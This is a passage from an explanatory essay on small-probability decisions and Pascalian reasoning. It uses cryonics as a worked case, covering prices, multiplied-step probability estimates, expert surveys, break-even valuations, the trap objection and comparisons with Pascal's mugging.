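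Suppose a bet takes one unit of value from the woman in exchange for a chance p of an enormous prize. Suppose also that her background uncertainty is spread so widely that, for any very bad level, her total is only 1 per cent less likely to fall below it than below the level one unit higher. If she takes the bet and doesn't win, she is about 1 per cent more likely to end up below any very bad level. The prize can make up for this only if it rescues her in at least 1 per cent of cases, so p must be at least 1 per cent, however big the prize is. A coin toss to win three units or lose one easily meets the same requirement.

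The rule can therefore require ordinary good bets while letting her refuse long shots. But greater uncertainty lowers the minimum chance, and *Tiny probabilities of great value* notes that the rule can still require fanatical choices.

The rule is also less useful for decisions about one's own survival. Tarsney argues that enough background uncertainty is unavoidable for people who care about the total value in the world, since nobody knows how much there is. His results also require the background value to be independent of the choice and its outcome. But for a woman who cares only about her own life, most of what happens to her later depends on whether she survives. Without background uncertainty, the rule lets her refuse tiny chances but also spend everything on them.

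### Many bets and single bets

*In conclusion* (Armstrong 2009) suggests that how we should treat a bet depends on how many bets we will make. A cautious person might refuse to pay $1 for a one-in-ten chance of $20, because she will probably lose. But if she can make a thousand such bets, she can expect to win about $2,000 for the $1,000 she pays, and her chance of losing money overall is less than one in a million. Even someone who dislikes risk should accept the series. Armstrong concludes that people should maximise expected utility in nearly all their decisions, because the combined result of many bets is fairly predictable.

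He makes an exception for rare, extreme events such as the Lifespan Dilemma or a single encounter with Pascal's mugger. Nobody makes enough of those choices for the results to average out, so he thinks using expected utility is optional there. He would penalise options with an extremely wide spread of results. But he accepts that someone who expected to meet the mugger an enormous number of times would have to use expected utility.

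This fits the thousand sellers, whose combined offers almost certainly achieve nothing. It is less clear how it applies to the thousand treatments. Gains in money accumulate, but a woman needs only one cure. She would need about 30,000 of these treatments to have a 95 per cent chance of surviving. A series of 1,000 gives her too good a chance to ignore, but she still can't rely on the law of averages to save her.

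### Rules of thumb

Some people use a threshold without claiming that it belongs in a theory of rationality. One supporter of cryonics, who had learned to judge odds by playing war games with dice, set his at about 1 in 1,296, the chance of rolling four sixes in a row. He thought the odds of revival were much better than that, but said he would give up on cryonics if someone convinced him they were below 1 in 1,000.

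One possible reason for such a cut-off is that guesses about very small probabilities are unreliable. A $1 ticket with a known 1-in-10,000 chance of winning $1 million is an excellent buy, but nobody can calculate the odds of revival that way. Still, an unreliable guess can be too low as well as too high, so rounding it down to zero doesn't correct it. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is 5 per cent, the overall chance is at least 1 in 200.

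In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky offers a similar rule of thumb. He thinks people who build their lives around odds of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly fail, however large the reward, but he also warns them to check that the chance is really that small. When the physicist Leo Szilard tried to get Enrico Fermi to take nuclear chain reactions seriously, Fermi called them a remote possibility. Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if we may die of it.

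Yudkowsky sees no physical reason for Fermi to have put the chance even as low as ten per cent, and suspects he would have named a smaller figure if he had foreseen Rabi's reply. Yudkowsky adds that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing every step that has to go right and leaving out the other ways it could succeed.

He applies his rule to whole projects, not to each contribution. Giving an extra dollar to a large project with a serious chance of success may raise that chance only minutely, but he doesn't count it as a Pascalian gamble. By that standard, a woman whose plan has a 9.5 per cent chance of saving her can accept a treatment that adds slightly less than 1 in 10,000 to that chance, and refuse a plan whose total chance is 1 in 10,000.

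## Cryonics as a worked case

Cryonics has a published price, and many people have tried to estimate the odds of revival. We can therefore work out how highly a buyer must value revival for the purchase to make sense, and whether justifying it also requires the claim that any chance of survival outweighs everything else.

### What cryonics costs

According to *Alcor vs Cryonics Institute*, Alcor charges $220,000 to preserve a whole body and $80,000 for a head alone. Nectome, which sells a competing method, quoted the same whole-body price from Alcor's website in 2026. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan charges between $28,000 and $45,000, depending on membership. Tomorrow Biostasis, in Berlin, charges €200,000 for a body or €75,000 for a brain, plus €50 a month for membership (Fortune, 2024). Customers can cover the lump sum with life insurance.

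The Cryonics Institute's price doesn't include a standby team, which waits near a dying customer to start work as soon as she is legally dead. *The Total Cost of Biostasis* warns that people without a team are likely to suffer long delays and more damage. It estimates the total cost for an annual member, including a team, at $113,000, so $100,000 is a reasonable round figure for the calculations here.

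Fortune put the number of people preserved worldwide at around 500. That may be slightly low, since the Cryonics Institute has 276 and *A Mathematical Model of Alcor's Economic Survival* counts another 248 at Alcor. Nobody has revived any of them, and according to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, no complex organism has ever been revived after the full procedure.

### Multiplying the steps

In *Low Probability Gambles*, the economist Friedman lists six things that have to go right for cryonics to work. He must die in a way that leaves his brain intact, someone must notice that he is an Alcor member and call, and Alcor must reach him in time. Medicine must then learn to revive him and cure whatever killed him, Alcor must survive until it does, and somebody must choose to bring him back. He can't tell whether the chance of all six happening is 10 per cent, 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent.

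Kaufman (2011), in *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, goes further and lists about thirty ways to fail, from botched paperwork to a future in which nobody cares enough to revive him. He estimates the chance of each failure assuming none of the earlier ones has happened, then multiplies the chances of avoiding them. In 2012, a group from the online forum LessWrong used this method and got results from 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,500. They disagreed most about whether current methods preserve enough of the brain.

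Such a wide range is unsurprising, because small differences in each guess greatly change the product. If each of thirty steps has a 90 per cent chance of going right, the overall chance is 4.2 per cent, but at 80 per cent each it falls to about 0.12 per cent.

The method can make the odds look too poor. Someone who never gives a step more than 95 per cent, even when she is almost sure of it, can't get above about 21 per cent after thirty steps. Her estimate will also be too low if she treats linked steps as independent. Suppose society has a 50 per cent chance of staying rich and peaceful, and this alone decides both whether the cryonics company survives and whether people are willing to pay for revivals. The chance of passing both steps is then 50 per cent, but multiplying their chances as if they were independent gives 25. Kaufman's rule of estimating each step on the assumption that every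 earlier one went well avoids this mistake, but only if people manage to follow it.

It can also make the odds look too good. A list may omit a step, and people who think a step is unlikely tend to write down a round number such as 20 per cent when the true probability might be one in a million. A single error of that size makes the whole estimate worthless.

Kaufman's readers found that he had overestimated some risks and underestimated others. He first put the chance that the company would accidentally let him thaw at 40 per cent, then cut it to 5 per cent after someone pointed out that frozen bodies take a long time to warm up. This raised his estimate of the overall chance of success by more than half. Another reader thought 6 per cent was too low for the risk of dying where nobody could freeze him in time, and Kaufman agreed that he had overlooked heart attacks far from a hospital.

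There is a little evidence for some steps. Asterisk describes an early cryonics company that failed and let its clients thaw. Alcor now keeps a patient trust fund, which held about $70,000 per patient in 2022. Spending 3 per cent of that each year would provide about $2,100 per patient for storage.

### What neuroscientists and doctors think

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists about the step that divided the LessWrong group. Respondents imagined that a laboratory animal's brain had been successfully preserved, first with chemicals that fix the tissue in place and then with deep cold, and estimated the probability that it would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories". The median answer was 41 per cent, but respondents disagreed widely, with answers clustering around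 10 and 75 per cent. The median probability that a computer emulation reproducing the animal's memories could in theory be based on the preserved brain was 40 per cent. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that the first emulation of a human brain would exist by about 2125.

There is some evidence that memories don't depend on continuous brain activity. *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie et al., 2024) cites operations in which surgeons cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, with no major effect on long-term memory. But those patients' brains were never frozen, so we can't learn from these operations how much damage freezing does.

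The survey has other limits. Only 12 per cent of the memory specialists and 7 per cent of the other neuroscientists replied. The question assumed perfect preservation by a chemical method that most cryonics organisations don't use, and real patients often go without blood flow for some time before preservation. Kendziorra also works for the European Biostasis Foundation, and biostasis is another name for cryonics.

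Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), in *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, put a similar question to 334 American doctors. The doctors' median estimate was 25.5 per cent, again for a patient whose brain structure was intact. The paper compares this with resuscitation after a cardiac arrest outside hospital, where 22 per cent of patients survive long enough to be admitted. But the 22 per cent comes from counting actual patients, whereas the 25.5 per cent is a guess about whether the necessary information would still be there.

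Revival also requires the company to survive and somebody to develop the technology and use it, so the chance of revival is lower than either median. If all the other steps together have a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of revival is 4 per cent using the neuroscientists' median of 40 per cent, and about 2.6 per cent using the doctors' median.

### What a revived life would have to be worth

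We can find the break-even point as we did for the magic bean. At $100,000 and a 4 per cent chance, the revived life must be worth

$100,000 / 0.04 = $2.5 million.

At 1 in 1,500, it must be worth $150 million.

| Chance of revival | Value at which $100,000 breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $200,000 |
| 4 per cent | $2.5 million |
| 1 in 142 | $14.2 million |
| 1 in 1,500 | $150 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion |
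| 1 in a billion | $100 trillion |

The third row matches the US government's figure for a statistical life. Someone who puts the chance of revival above 1 in 142 can justify the purchase if she values a revived life as highly as the government values an ordinary one. She doesn't need to think that survival outweighs everything else.

At 1 in 1,500, she has to value a revived life more than ten times as highly. She might do so if she expected it to be very long. Friedman thinks that medicine good enough to revive him could probably cure ageing too. If 40 more years are worth $14.2 million to her and every year is worth the same, a revived life would have to last about 420 years to be worth $150 million. But if the value of her life levels off according to the formula used earlier, with a constant of 100, even an endless life is worth only about $43 million to her. She should then refuse any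 chance worse than about 1 in 430.

An ordinary finite value on revival is enough to justify buying cryonics at most of the probabilities in the LessWrong group's range, and the prospect of a long revived life could justify it at the rest. The buyer needs the claim that any chance of survival outweighs everything else only if she insists that she would pay however bad the odds were. Friedman thinks membership is worth the price at a 10 per cent chance of revival but not at 0.01 per cent, which at $100,000 implies that he values revival at between $1 million and $1 billion.

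Kaufman estimated that he would pay about $10,000 a year for cryonics if it were certain to work. Since he expected it to cost $300 a year, he would sign up only if the odds of success were at least 1 in 33. At odds of 1 in 1,500, he would pay less than $7 a year by the same reasoning. This test may be too strict, because the amount he could pay for certain revival depends on his income as well as on how much he wants to live.

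The table also assumes that money paid at death is a real loss to the buyer. A woman with no heirs who already owns a life insurance policy gives up very little by naming a cryonics company as the beneficiary, so she can reasonably accept much worse odds.

### The medallion

Alcor gives its members a medallion with instructions for medical staff. Friedman was about to walk ten minutes to post a letter when he realised that his medallion was upstairs. He went back for it, then asked whether he should have.

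He found that he could answer without re-estimating the odds of revival. Let R be the value to him of having Alcor's services when he dies, which is the chance of revival multiplied by the value of being revived. If he was right to join, R is greater than the cost of membership, C. The medallion matters only if he dies on the walk, so fetching it is worth roughly w × R, where w is the chance of dying on the walk. He should therefore fetch it whenever he would pay less than w × C to avoid going upstairs.

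Suppose a man has a 1 per cent chance of dying in the coming year, spread evenly over it. His chance of dying during a twenty-minute round trip is about 1 in 2.6 million. If membership costs $100,000, w × C is just under 4 cents. At $20 an hour, that pays for about seven seconds of his time.

If fetching the medallion takes a minute, the rule doesn't imply that he should go, but it doesn't imply that he should leave it behind either, because R may be much greater than C. He should go if R is at least $880,000, in which case he paid a fraction of membership's value to him. Friedman adds that the calculation is rough because the odds of revival depend on how he dies and are probably best after a slow death in hospital.

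The rule applies to anyone who has accepted a price for a small chance and then faces a smaller one. Someone who has paid $100,000 once has a reason to pay a few cents for something that matters one time in 2.6 million, but not another $100,000. Someone who gave survival strict priority would have to fetch the medallion every time, unless climbing the stairs was more dangerous than going without it.

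### Waking up somewhere worse than death

Story argues that a cryonics customer risks more than money, because she might wake up in a life that is no longer worth living and be unable to end it. He calls this the trap objection, and it challenges the simplest argument for cryonics, in which money is all she can lose. In one of his examples, freezing has damaged her brain, and advanced medicine keeps her alive for centuries with severe dementia. In another, a company runs her mind on a computer at a thousand times normal speed and won't let her leave, so fifty years outside feel like 50,000 years of misery.

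Friedman partly allows for this by counting revival as a win only if he prefers the new world to being dead. But a life in a trap is worse than never waking up, so we need to subtract it from the expected value.

Suppose a good revived life is worth $5 million to a woman and her chance of revival is 4 per cent. If every revival is good, the chance is worth $200,000. If one revival in ten is a trap that is as bad as a good life is good, the chance is worth

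0.036 × $5 million − 0.004 × $5 million = $160,000,

and she should still pay $100,000. If the trap is ten times as bad, the second term rises to $200,000 and the total falls to −$20,000. She should then refuse cryonics even if it is free.

One reply is that cryonics organisations would never revive a patient into such a life, but Story answers that the people who promise this will probably be dead before anyone can revive her. A better reply is that ordinary medicine carries the same kind of risk. Story himself says that people with late-stage Alzheimer's disease are often in a trap, yet few of us would refuse a heart operation at sixty because it might let us live long enough to develop dementia. We think the good years are likely enough to outweigh the danger. A cryonics customer can think the same, though she has much less evidence.

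The objection is more damaging to someone who relies on a very long life to make a tiny chance worthwhile. If the prospect of a million good years can justify accepting very poor odds, then even a very small risk of a trap can be unacceptable when it would mean a million terrible years. Giving endless life infinite value doesn't help, because endless misery would then be infinitely bad, and one infinity can't be subtracted from the other in expected utility theory. Someone who gives survival strict priority has to accept the trap, since she ranks being alive first whatever the life is like.

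### Better uses of the money

Kaufman calculated that even with a 1 in 2 chance of success, cryonics would prevent death less efficiently than a donation to the health charity VillageReach. He concluded that the money for cryonics had to come out of what he spends on himself. He considered the reply that a revived person might enjoy thousands of excellent years, but thought this was much less likely than revival alone.

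This objection is strong against anyone who defends cryonics as a way of doing good, but weaker against someone who would otherwise spend the money on a boat. She could also spend it on other ways of staying alive. At the government's rate, $100,000 of ordinary safety measures would raise her chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A 4 per cent chance of revival is nearly six times as large, while a 1-in-1,500 chance is about a tenth as large. If she agrees with the pessimists, wanting to live is a reason to buy the safety measures first, as long as she can find enough of them at that price.

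### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Critics often compare cryonics to Pascal's wager, where the reward for believing in God is infinite, and to Pascal's mugging, where a stranger promises an enormous reward but offers no evidence.

Some defenders of cryonics invite comparison with Pascal's wager. The Prindle Institute's *The Pascal's Wager of Cryopreservation* scores revival at 1, paying for cryonics but never being revived at −0.5, missing a chance of revival at −1 and an ordinary death at 0. It then adds up the scores for each choice, which gives 0.5 for signing up and −1 for refusing but ignores how likely each outcome is. If p is the chance that cryonics works, signing up is worth p − 0.5(1 − p) and refusing is worth −p, so signing up is better only if p is above 20 per cent. The scoring also treats a missed revival as worse than an ordinary death, although the person is dead either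 way. If both are scored at 0, p has to be above one third.

The estimates for cryonics are also far higher than any sensible estimate for the mugger. If we give him one chance in a quadrillion, the LessWrong group's most pessimistic figure is more than 600 billion times as large. At those odds, handing him $100 makes sense only if the reward is worth at least $100 quadrillion.

Evidence can also change estimates of the odds that cryonics will work. Kaufman mentions a rabbit kidney that researchers cooled to a glassy state, rewarmed and put back into the rabbit, which it then kept alive. This is a reason to take cryonics more seriously than the magic bean, though he doesn't think it settles anything about brains. If researchers preserved an animal, revived it and found that it still remembered a maze, everyone's estimates should rise sharply.

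A small chance alone doesn't make a decision Pascalian. Friedman points out that a seat belt is very unlikely to matter on any one trip, and a first date is very unlikely to lead to marriage. Both take little enough time and effort to be worth doing at those odds. A supporter of cryonics who would give up on it if the chance of success fell below 1 in 1,000 is making the same kind of judgement.

The comparison to a magic bean is fair when someone says the odds don't matter. According to the Prindle Institute, many advocates claim that even a minute chance is infinitely preferable to the certain death of burial or cremation. Someone who believes this can still choose cryonics over the bean, because she has only one body and cryonics gives it the better chance, but she would have to buy the bean if it were the only offer.
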